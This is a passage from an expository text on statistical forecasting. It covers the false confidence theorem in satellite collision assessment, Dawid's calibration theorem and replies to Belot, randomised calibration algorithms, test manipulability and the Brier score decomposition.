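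That example is harmless, because nobody would pick out the interval around the true value without knowing that value. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that such statements in a sense obviously exist, and that most statisticians therefore haven't taken the theorem very seriously. The satellite example is more worrying because the false statement, that two objects will miss each other, is the one the operator most needs to judge correctly.

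Operators estimate from tracking data how close two objects will pass. A collision happens if the true distance is less than R, the combined radius of the objects. Suppose the estimate of their relative position has errors of standard deviation S in each direction of the plane in which they pass. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell-shaped hill centred on the estimated position, and the collision probability is the share of it within a distance R of a direct hit. This share is greatest when the estimate itself is a direct hit:

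$$P(\text{collision}) \le 1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}$$

If S is ten times R, the upper bound is 0.5%, so the operator always calculates a probability of at least 99.5% that the objects will miss, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say the ratio is normally above ten, since satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres. They also checked the 0.044% threshold above which NASA's collision-risk group treated a probability as high risk. The table shows how both figures change with the quality of the data.

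| S divided by R | Lowest possible probability of a miss | Chance of flagging a head-on collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 91% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 0% |

Beyond a certain point, worse data make satellites look safer. Balch and colleagues blame the rule that probabilities add up to one, since a low probability of a collision then means a high probability of a miss. They prefer a belief function, which can give little support to both. A simple one can be built from a 95% confidence region. It gives 95% support to any statement that is true throughout the region, and none to other statements. A false statement then gets 95% support at most 5% of the time. For satellites, this means drawing a region around each object's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. If the regions extend four standard deviations, at most 0.227%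 of close approaches would end in a collision.

Martin (2024) shows that the problem extends to many statements about curved quantities. Suppose two normal means are the coordinates of a point at distance 1 from the origin, and each is measured with standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, the false claim that the distance is more than 1 gets a posterior probability of 61% if the reading is exactly at the origin, and more for any other reading. The problem does not affect statements that divide the parameter space along a straight line. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, take the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, each estimated from 100 readings with standard deviation 1. More than 80% of the time, the posterior gives at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio is not between 6 and 14. But the standard error of each average is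 as large as the larger mean, so these data contain almost no information about the ratio.

### Replies to the theorem

The main Bayesian reply is that the theorem holds θ fixed, while a posterior is only guaranteed to be right on average over the prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* treats false confidence as a case of a wrong prior, since a fixed θ amounts to a prior concentrated on one point. On this view the 99.5% may be correct. If true positions were spread evenly, about 199 of every 200 approaches with S ten times R and an estimated direct hit would be harmless.

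The question then is whether the prior fits the traffic in orbit. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, note that the usual collision probability implicitly assumes a flat prior, so it may not match the long-run frequency of collisions. They compared the accumulated collision probabilities for two satellites with a standard debris model. The accumulated probability was close to the model's figure for one satellite and much higher for the other. They had expected the flat prior to make the probabilities too low, so the flat prior does not simply understate the risk. Actual collisions are too rare to show which figure is right.

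The same team calculated how often a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch a head-on collision, given the tracking errors that three missions had experienced. The averages were 71%, 39% and 70%. These rates are low, and they don't depend on a prior for the satellites' positions.

However, a rule that catches nearly every collision requires many more manoeuvres. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman examined about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft. One day before the closest approach, the usual probability rule called for 33 manoeuvres and a 95% overlap rule for 335. They accept that a low probability from poor data allows no conclusion about safety, and compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. But they recommend acting only on positive evidence of danger, because manoeuvres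 carry risks and interrupt missions, and operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track.

The overlap rule puts the operator in the position of de Finetti's inspector. It limits the share of collisions that go unnoticed, but nearly all of its alarms would be false. To decide whether a particular manoeuvre is worth making, the operator needs the probability of a collision given the data, and so a prior that roughly matches the frequencies in orbit.

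Other frequentists want to keep probability-like statements but calculate them differently. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) derive a confidence distribution directly for the distance between the objects, instead of first deriving one for their positions. In their simulations, the true distance is 1.99 and a collision happens below 2. Their method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of data sets, however noisy the data. The flat-prior posterior gives a miss more than 95% probability increasingly often as the noise grows. When the estimated distance is 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5, their method gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the posterior probability is about 5%.

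Lee and Lee (2023) defend this approach in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, arguing that a method needs to protect only against the false statements that matter, in this case that the objects will miss. They also criticise belief functions. If the true distance is exactly R, the belief in a collision is zero half the time, so an operator who treated low belief in a collision as evidence of a miss would be wrong half the time. Defenders of belief functions can reply that low belief in a collision does not imply belief in a miss.

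To keep its long-run rates correct, the confidence distribution sometimes has to put a point mass of confidence on a distance of exactly zero. Lee and Lee consider an estimated distance of 1, an error with standard deviation 100 and a collision radius of 2. The confidence in a collision is then above 99.9%, while the flat-prior posterior gives about 0.02%. They count this in favour of the confidence distribution, because the operator would not ignore the danger. But a measurement whose error is fifty times the collision radius cannot justify near-certainty of a collision. A method with exactly the right long-run rate is plainly wrong here about the data at hand, and Balch and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not answer this classic Bayesian criticism.

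## Must a coherent forecaster expect to be calibrated?

Statisticians calculate coverage and average coverage from a model, whereas a weather forecaster's record compares forecasts with what actually happened. Coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain in advance that their records will be calibrated, even though every forecaster ought to take the risk of a bad record seriously.

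J. W. Pratt discovered a simple case of this and described it in an unpublished Harvard seminar paper in 1962. Suppose a forecaster in Denver names a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Temperatures on successive days are related, so the forecaster names a higher median after a hot day. If each median takes account of everything the forecaster knows, the forecaster's probability that the temperature will exceed it is one half, whatever happened before. In the forecaster's opinion, then, the days above and below the median behave like independent tosses of a fair coin.

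The forecaster gives a probability of about 1 in 1.8 billion to the temperature exceeding the median on at least 80 of the first 100 days. This follows from coherence and feedback alone, however little the forecaster knows about the weather.

### Dawid's theorem

In 1982 Dawid extended Pratt's result from medians to forecasts of any kind. Each evening the forecaster gives a probability for some event the next day, such as rain. A critic picks the days on which to test the forecasts, such as Tuesdays, days with a forecast between 29% and 31%, or days after a bad miss. The critic can choose day by day in any way, as long as each choice depends only on what the forecaster knew the evening before.

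Dawid proved that the forecaster must believe with probability one that, if the critic picks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast for those days and the share of them with rain tends to zero. Picking the days with forecasts near 30% tests one point on the ordinary calibration curve. The event can also change from day to day. For example, if the forecaster states a 75% credible interval for each day's temperature, they must believe with probability one that the share of intervals containing the temperature tends to 75%.

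The critic must choose each day before knowing whether it rains, because otherwise they could pick only dry days. The critic also cannot use information that the forecaster lacks, such as a satellite picture, because with it they might well find days on which the forecasts are too low.

For the proof, let y be 1 if it rains on a given day and 0 if not, and let f be the forecast from the evening before. Let s be 1 if the critic picks the day and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of days picked so far, including that one. The proof tracks a running total of the errors, each divided by n, starting from the first day picked:

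$$U_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i\,(y_i - f_i)}{n_i}$$

1. Given what the forecaster knows the evening before, the expected value of each new term is zero. Coherence makes f the conditional probability of rain, so the expected error is zero. The rule for the critic ensures that s and n are already fixed at that point, so they can't favour errors in one direction. Feedback ensures that the forecaster knows the earlier errors, so the expected value stays zero whatever they were.
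2. The total therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the terms. A yes-or-no event has a variance of at most 1/4, and dividing by n shrinks the successive variances by factors of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41.
3. By the martingale convergence theorem, winnings with a bounded variance settle down to a finite limit with probability one. This step uses countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities.
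4. If a sum of errors divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on settles down, the plain average of the errors must tend to zero. (If every error were 0.1, for example, the total would be 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.) This fact is called Kronecker's lemma. The average error is exactly the gap between the observed share and the average forecast.

The "probability one" is the forecaster's own probability. The proof doesn't assume that the days are independent, that conditions stay the same, or that any of the forecaster's beliefs are true. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being perfectly calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

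### A forecaster who counts rainy days

Dawid's own example is a forecaster who thinks that it rains each day independently with the same unknown probability, and who has a uniform prior for that probability. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast for the next day is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

The forecast starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first day is wet, and is 51/102, or 50%, after 50 wet days out of 100. If the share of rainy days settles to some value, the forecasts approach the same value. The later forecasts are then nearly equal, and the calibration curve shrinks to a point on the diagonal. This happens for almost any kind of weather, so the curve is a poor test of the forecaster's beliefs.

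Suppose the weather is really a Markov chain in which rain follows a wet day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. Half of all days are wet in the long run, the forecasts approach 50%, and the calibration curve looks perfect. But a critic who picks only the days after rain will find that it rains on 80% of them, against forecasts of about 50%. The forecaster had given probability zero to a lasting gap like this.

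Keeping separate counts for days after rain and days after dry weather would solve the problem, because the forecasts would then approach 80% and 20%. But the new forecaster can fail a different test. Suppose rain depends in the same way on the weather two days earlier, and not on yesterday's. It then rains half the time after wet days and half the time after dry ones, so both forecasts approach 50% and the forecaster passes the old test. But two days after rain, it rains 80% of the time, while the forecast is still close to 50%.

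Dawid shows that a forecaster's probabilities converge to the true ones if the model contains the true distribution, the prior leaves out no part of the model, and enough data would identify the parameter. The forecasts are then calibrated, with true probability one, on any test set that the theorem allows. Dawid says that failing such a test discredits the whole model.

### Without feedback

The first step of the proof fails for a quiz contestant who gives probabilities for a hundred statements and learns the answers only at the end, because knowing about earlier errors might have changed the later forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, examined this case for events that the person considers exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The person expects to be well calibrated on such events if and only if they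 regard the events as independent.

For example, suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior for the fraction of white balls in an urn of red and white balls, and must give probabilities for a long series of draws before seeing any of them. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn. The forecaster gives white a 50% probability on every draw. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, de Finetti proved that the observed share in an infinite exchangeable sequence converges to a limit that is itself uncertain, and that the prior describes this uncertainty. Here the limit is the urn's white fraction, so the forecaster gives only a 10% probability to a long-run share between 45% and 55%. A forecaster who regarded the draws as independent would be certain of the limit in advance. If the forecaster sees each result before forecasting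 the next draw, the forecasts follow the counting rule and approach the true fraction, whatever it is.

People without feedback can therefore doubt their own calibration and still be coherent. In 1977 J. M. Harrison considered someone who estimates unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the population of the Soviet Union. Harrison argued that people unsure of their calibration should never treat two such estimates as independent, because the same person makes both. If the tower turns out to be taller than their median, they should suspect that their other medians are also too low. Dawid's forecaster, however, would already have taken this suspicion into account when setting the next median.

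Many experiments on overconfidence use quizzes without feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein point out that earlier studies had not checked whether participants regarded the questions as independent, although they guess the findings of overconfidence are still valid.

### Why a coherent forecaster can't recalibrate

Dawid concludes that a forecaster who gets feedback cannot coherently correct for a bad record. In the invented record behind the calibration curve, it rained on 20% of the days with a forecast of 10%, so the forecaster might want to say 20% whenever 10% comes to mind. Without feedback, the forecaster would learn the record only after arriving at the 10%, and changing to 20% would be ordinary learning. With feedback, the forecaster already knew the record when arriving at the 10%, so the correction gives two probabilities to the same event on the same information. An opponent could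 then buy a bet on rain from the forecaster at 0.1 and sell it back at 0.2.

A separate problem affects every recalibration rule that depends only on the stated number, with or without feedback. Suppose the same forecaster divides the possible temperatures into ten bands and gives each a probability of 10%. Changing every 10% to 20% would make the probabilities add up to 200%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that such a rule can keep probabilities coherent only if it leaves every number unchanged. If n mutually exclusive events cover all the possibilities and each has probability 1/n, the rule gives them all the same revised probability. These must add up to 1, so each is still 1/n. Any k of these events together had probability k/n, and adding their revised probabilities gives k/n again.

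This leaves some room for correction. A forecaster who overestimates the chance of rain can lower an 80% forecast of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% forecast of dry weather to 30%, as long as an 80% forecast of dry weather doesn't also become 70%. Recalibration can also help if the original forecasts violated the laws of probability, which Kadane and Fischhoff say psychological research gives good reason to expect of people's judgments. Dawid's objection still stands, because a coherent forecaster who gets feedback has no reason to correct even the rain forecasts. Correcting the calibration curve may not be enough anyway. The forecaster who counted rainy days already had a perfect curve, but the forecasts after every wet day were 30 points too low.

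Dawid saw this as a paradox for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no realistic forecaster would rule it out, but a coherent one has to give it probability zero. Many Bayesians accept what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. The rule can't hold literally, since a dart has probability zero of hitting any given point, so Dawid limited it to events that people cannot reasonably ignore, which include miscalibration. He doubted that any coherent distribution could avoid the problem by taking the forecaster's own record into account, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

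### Is one's own distribution only provisional?

Kadane accepts the theorem but doesn't find it paradoxical. In his view, it means only that in the infinitely distant future a forecaster expects to have learned all that can be learned about tomorrow's rain, apart from some irreducible chance. The theorem concerns a limit, which no finite record can contradict, because any initial record is compatible with any long-run share.

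This is correct, but a coherent forecaster must also hold strong opinions about finite records. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to fair games of this kind, the probability that the observed share and the average forecast differ by at least ε over n picked days is at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For a gap of 10 percentage points over 1,000 days, this is about 4 in a billion. The forecaster must accept this figure for every test a critic might choose in advance, though many forecasters have gaps that large in practice. Kadane's point about limits therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

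Kadane's other argument is better. Dawid assumes that the forecaster has a probability distribution over everything that could ever become relevant to the forecasts. Kadane says that no human could write it down, because that would mean listing all future observations and even all future meteorological theories, saying how each combination would affect the forecast, and never forgetting anything. Anyone who had such a distribution would already have decided how to respond to every possible record, including a terrible one, and so would have no reason to change anything when the terrible record arrived. Nobody has such a distribution. What people call their distribution is a rough approximation to what they would believe on reflection, and revising an approximation is not obviously irrational.

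A forecaster can also respond coherently to a pattern they have thought of beforehand. Suppose someone gives 99% probability to the view that days are independent and 1% to the Markov chain with 80% and 20%. If the chain is correct, updating by Bayes' theorem will usually shift most of the probability to it within two months, and the forecasts will change accordingly. But this forecaster, too, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, and cannot respond coherently to a pattern that the prior left out.

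Dawid proposes that forecasters treat their own distributions as a hospital would treat a computer program for medical diagnosis. The hospital trusts the program only while it seems to work, and modifies or replaces it when its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. A forecaster should likewise choose some tests in advance and treat a failure as evidence against the whole distribution, much as in a significance test. George Box had proposed something similar for checking statistical models. Dawid admits that this process is incoherent and is not guaranteed to produce better calibration than a coherent forecaster would achieve.

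*The calibration question* defends the more traditional view that a forecaster may reasonably blame a bad record on bad luck, since every coherent opinion is well calibrated by its own standards. The forecaster should weigh this explanation against the possibility that they knew too little. But a coherent forecaster has already worked out how probable such bad luck was. When that probability is 4 in a billion, ignorance is a much better explanation.

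### Belot's charge of pride

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) turned Dawid's worry into a general argument against Bayesianism as an account of rational belief. In his example, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. After each digit, the agent gives a probability that the whole sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats one block of digits forever. The agent succeeds if this probability eventually stays above one half when the sequence is periodic, or below one half when it is not.

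Any finite run of data could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot therefore thinks it reasonable to be open-minded, meaning that further data could always push the probability of a periodic sequence above or below one half. Suppose, for example, that an agent gives 50% probability to fair coin tosses and divides the other 50% among all the periodic sequences, with 5% going to endless zeros. After ten zeros, the probability of a periodic sequence is at least 99%. A suitable run of irregular digits then rules out the most likely periodic sequences and brings that probability below one half. If all the data so far then repeat enough times, the probability rises above one half again, because coin tosses become less likely to have produced the data, while the sequence that repeats this block for ever still fits perfectly. If the data keep alternating in this way, the agent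 never settles on an answer.

Sequences like this exist for every open-minded prior, but the agent gives them a total probability of zero. This follows from the martingale convergence theorem used in Dawid's proof, since the probability that an agent gives to a hypothesis also behaves like winnings in a fair game. Belot objects that someone could favor a prior and still think it has some chance of failing, which coherence rules out. Changing the prior to handle the sequences on which it fails doesn't help, because the new prior fails on others and gives those probability zero.

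Belot adds that the failures are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns adding as many digits as they like. The first player wants the agent to succeed, and the second wants the agent to fail. On every turn, the second player can add digits that push the probability above one half and then below it, so the second player can always win. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. The sequences on which an open-minded agent succeeds are therefore meagre.

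The same game applies to calibration. If the digits record snow, the opponent can make it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and do this for long enough on each turn to outweigh everything before. Belot shows in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) that calibration fails for topologically typical sequences, whatever the forecaster's prior. Unlike real snow, though, the opponent's snow depends on the forecasts.

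### Replies to Belot

Many Bayesians reject the topological standard. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that it is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. On each turn of the game, the opponent could add enough zeros to bring the share of ones below 1%, and then enough ones to bring it above 99%, so the share never settles down in a topologically typical sequence. An agent who believed that the data would be typical would have to be certain that a coin's share of heads would swing between these extremes forever. Cisewski and colleagues suggest a different standard of modesty, which is that people with rival scientific opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes.

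Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that this misreads Belot, who never asked anyone to believe that the data will be typical. Their stronger version of the argument uses an analogy with de Finetti, who opposed making countable additivity compulsory. One can object to a rule that forbids an opinion without holding that opinion. On this reading, Belot needs only that a rational person may have some doubt about success. The reply about frequencies is then much weaker, although it still shows that topological typicality is a poor guide to how much doubt to have.

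Another reply is to give up countable additivity. An agent can then think that a 1 will eventually appear while giving probability zero to its first appearing on any particular day, as in a lottery over all the whole numbers. Suppose an agent gives 50% probability to this hypothesis and 50% to zeros for ever. Both hypotheses give probability one to zeros over any finite number of days, so the agent's probabilities stay at 50% while only zeros appear. The agent knows in advance that it will never find out the truth if the zeros go on for ever, so it gives 50% probability to never learning the answer.

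Giving up the rule also allows worse failures. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a sequence of digits ends in zeros for ever and is undecided between two views. On the first, the digits are all zeros until a day drawn from the infinite lottery and fair coin tosses afterwards. On the second, they are coin tosses until such a day and zeros afterwards. If the first view is right, a 1 will eventually appear. Under that view, the agent gave zero probability to a 1 appearing by any particular day, so when one appears, the agent becomes certain of the second view, which is false, and nothing later changes this.

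Ruobin Gong and colleagues call such beliefs deceptive, and show that the modest priors proposed by Adam Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart support them. They argue that expecting to become certain of a falsehood is not modesty. Dropping countable additivity also makes little difference to the rain forecaster. Hoeffding's bound for 1,000 days needs only finite sums, at least if each day's information can take only finitely many forms, so the forecaster would still have to give a 10-point gap a probability of at most 4 in a billion.

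Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, thinks Belot's argument succeeds against agents with a single probability distribution but not against those who have a set of them. An example is the set of all half-and-half mixtures of fair coin tosses with a distribution over the periodic sequences that rules none of them out. If the data are all zeros, each mixture eventually gives more than 50% probability to a periodic sequence. But some mixtures give the all-zeros sequence such a low prior probability that this takes a million digits, and others take even longer. There is never a point at which every mixture has passed 50%, so the agent as a whole does not succeed. Each distribution in the set gives probability 1 to its own success, but the agent need not be certain of success. Weatherson compares the agent to a parliament, which can lack an opinion that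 every member holds.

In this example, modesty prevents the agent from ever becoming confident that an endless run of zeros is periodic. Weatherson recognizes the problem and also requires that some possible evidence would make the agent confident, which means using a smaller set. The same trade-off arises in forecasting. It is hard to show that a forecast of a 20% to 80% chance of rain is miscalibrated, but such a forecast is of little use.

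*Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which Bayesian agents succeed on topologically typical sequences, and shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which they don't. Agents can easily learn whether a 1 will ever appear, because typical sequences contain a 1 and seeing it settles the question. Whether a sequence is periodic is harder, because no finite amount of data can settle it either way. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider agents whose probabilities a computer could calculate, using the theory of algorithmic randomness, which defines precisely when a single sequence counts as typical under a given probability distribution. For such agents, the probability-zero exceptions to the convergence theorems become specific sequences that mathematicians can study.

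## Can a forecaster be calibrated whatever happens?

By Dawid's theorem, coherent forecasters who get feedback assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. A stronger guarantee would hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, however bad the forecaster's beliefs. No forecaster can have that guarantee against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. But forecasters who choose at random between two neighbouring probabilities can have it, as long as the opponent can't see the choice in advance.

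### Weather that defeats every method

An opponent who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50% defeats every method, Bayesian or not, because each forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Oakes used a milder version of this to prove that no prior is calibrated under every possible distribution for the weather. Here the opponent gives rain a chance f(p) that depends on the forecast p:

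$$f(p) = \begin{cases} p + \tfrac12 & \text{if } p \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 - p & \text{if } p > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the chance of rain after a forecast of p is f(p), and f(p) never equals p. For example, the chance is 80% after a 30% forecast and 30% after a 70% forecast. The days with a 30% forecast then behave like independent tosses of a coin that shows rain 80% of the time, so the share of those days with rain approaches 80%. The same kind of mismatch arises at every forecast that the forecaster keeps using. The function has to jump somewhere, as this one does at 50%. If it were continuous, f(p) would equal p for some p, and a forecaster who always gave that p would be calibrated.

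Dawid and Mark Schervish commented on Oakes's proof in the same journal issue. Dawid used the version in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster is a computer program, a second program could run the first and predict this weather perfectly, while the first is wrong every day.

Schervish showed that every method fails on uncountably many sequences. Suppose the opponent chooses the weather to defeat the method, except on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when the choice is free. The free days' share of all days shrinks to zero, so the method still fails, and infinitely many free choices give uncountably many sequences. Some sequences even defeat every program at once. The opponent can work against the programs in turn, returning to each one infinitely often and making each turn long enough to outweigh everything before it. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* reports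 Schervish's conclusion that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

Dawid replied that the set of sequences on which every program fails has probability zero for any Bayesian whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Belot answered that these sequences are still typical in the topological sense, because the second player in the game that defines typicality can make each program fail in turn. Belot compares this with Freedman's work on learning the probabilities of a process that has infinitely many possible outcomes. Typical priors fail there too, but some priors succeed whatever the true probabilities are, so a cautious Bayesian can choose one, whereas no prior for forecasting succeeds whatever happens.

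This matters less for weather than for outcomes that respond to forecasts. For example, a predicted traffic jam may never form because drivers heard the forecast and stayed home.

### Winning by randomising

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra changed the game so that the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the draw. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that happened on earlier days. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the opponent does.

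Foster published an explicit algorithm in 1999. In one version, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running gap for each percentage. The gap is the number of rainy days on which the forecaster gave that percentage, minus the number of rainy days that percentage implied. If any percentage has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, because the gap for 0% can't be negative and the gap for 100% can't be positive, there must be two neighbouring percentages where the lower has a positive gap and the upper a negative one.

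A forecaster might have seen 6 more rainy days than the 40% forecasts implied and 3 fewer than the 50% forecasts implied, giving gaps of +6 and −3. To keep the sum of the squared gaps small, the forecaster chooses 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, favoring the forecast whose gap is closer to zero. Apart from a term of at most 1 per day, the expected change in this sum is twice the chosen forecast's gap times the change in that gap, averaged over the random choice. If it rains, the gap rises by 0.6 for a 40% forecast or 0.5 for a 50% forecast. If it stays dry, the gap falls by 0.4 or 0.5, respectively.

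$$\text{rain: } \tfrac13 \cdot 6 \cdot 0.6 - \tfrac23 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.2 \qquad \text{dry: } -\tfrac13 \cdot 6 \cdot 0.4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.2$$

The two results are equal, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The 0.2 comes entirely from the ten-point distance between the two forecasts. In the long run, this method with ten-point steps keeps every gap below about 4% of the number of days, and finer steps lower that limit in proportion.

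The forecaster therefore needs very little randomness, only enough to hide which of two neighbouring numbers comes next. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart point out that even this is unnecessary if the test treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. Against an opponent who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can openly alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%. It then rains after every 49.9% and never after a 50.1%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but together they average 50%, and it rains on half the days.

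### How large an error the opponent can force

The usual measure of error adds up the absolute gaps for all the numbers the forecaster uses. For the invented forecaster behind the calibration curve, the gaps over the 650 days are 20, 6, 0, 6 and 12 rainy days, so the total error is 44.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a proof that also shows how the error grows with the number of days, T. If the opponent had to announce the chance of rain each evening, the forecaster could round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, which would add at most T/(2k) to the total error. Chance would add about ½√n to the gap of a number used n times, and so at most ½√((k + 1)T) over all k + 1 numbers. The minimax theorem for games between two players with opposite interests then implies that the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement, by randomising over methods.

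With a million days and k = 100, rounding and chance each add about 5,000 to the error, for a total of about 10,000, or 1% of the days. If k grows like the cube root of T, the error grows like T to the power 2/3. The guarantee is weak for short records. With 650 days and ten-point steps, it allows a total error of 75, more than the invented forecaster's 44.

Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount, using a forecaster that deliberately repairs old errors. If it has rained too often after 60% forecasts, and the chance of rain tomorrow is 55%, the forecaster says 60% again, which on average reduces the old gap. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, simplified the method and obtained the first explicit exponent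 below 2/3, 0.662942288. Ignoring constants, this reduces the error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500. These proofs use the minimax theorem and so give no practical algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, found an algorithm that also beats 2/3 and runs in a reasonable time.

An opponent can force an error that grows like T to the power 0.54389, so the best possible exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663. If nearby forecasts count as nearly the same, the best possible growth rate is √T. Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that no method can do better, and existing methods already achieve this rate. One of these methods doesn't randomise. On every sequence of a million days, its forecasts could be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

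### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can use Foster and Vohra's method to achieve calibration without knowing anything about the weather. Anyone who used calibration to identify good meteorologists would therefore also accept forecasters with no such knowledge.

A tester can make calibration harder by checking it on particular kinds of days, as Dawid's critic does. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can pass every check on any countable list of them, including all the checks that a computer program could carry out. But the forecaster has to learn patterns to pass them. For example, if the weather repeats two dry days and then two wet days for ever, the forecast chance of rain must eventually get close to 0% on the dry days and 100% on the wet days.

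Alvaro Sandroni then asked whether any other kind of test would do better. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and someone who forecasts the true chances passes with probability at least 95%, whatever those chances are. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass with probability at least 95%, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

A one-day test shows the problem. A fair test must pass anyone who knows the true chance of rain with probability at least 95%, so it can fail only forecasts below 5% when it rains and above 95% when it doesn't. Anyone who says 50% passes. For longer tests, the proof uses the minimax theorem again. If the opponent had to announce the distribution of the weather first, the forecaster could forecast from it and pass with probability at least 95%. The theorem then implies that some randomised method passes with the same probability without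 the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test.

The theorem proves that such a method exists but doesn't provide a usable one. With ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, there are 11¹⁰²³ non-random methods to choose among. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests without a fixed deadline, if the decision to reject depends only on predictions for situations that have already arisen. Some tests can screen out ignorant forecasters, but they have to use predictions that depend on data not yet observed, such as what the forecaster would say on Friday if it rained all week. A daily record of forecasts doesn't contain these predictions, though a scientific theory usually does.

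### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions tell you which days will be wet. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, distinguishes between them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

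The Brier score splits into two parts. For each forecast value p, let n be the number of days with that forecast and r the share of those days with rain. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_p \frac{n}{T}\,(r-p)^2 \;+\; \sum_p \frac{n}{T}\,r(1-r)$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration score, which measures how far the stated numbers are from the observed shares. The right-hand sum is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are on days with the same forecast and doesn't depend on the number attached to those days. For a calibrated forecaster, r equals p, so the refinement score measures sharpness and is low only if the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

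Foster and Hart add a forecaster who says 75% on the odd days and 25% on the even ones.

| Forecasts on odd and even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but much more accurate than the one who always says 50%. The invented forecaster with 650 days is a more ordinary case, with a calibration score of 0.007 and a refinement score of 0.205, or 0.211 in total. Most of that penalty comes from refinement, and part of it may be unavoidable, since nobody can expect a Brier score below 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. Always forecasting 43% gives a perfect calibration score but a worse total of 0.245.

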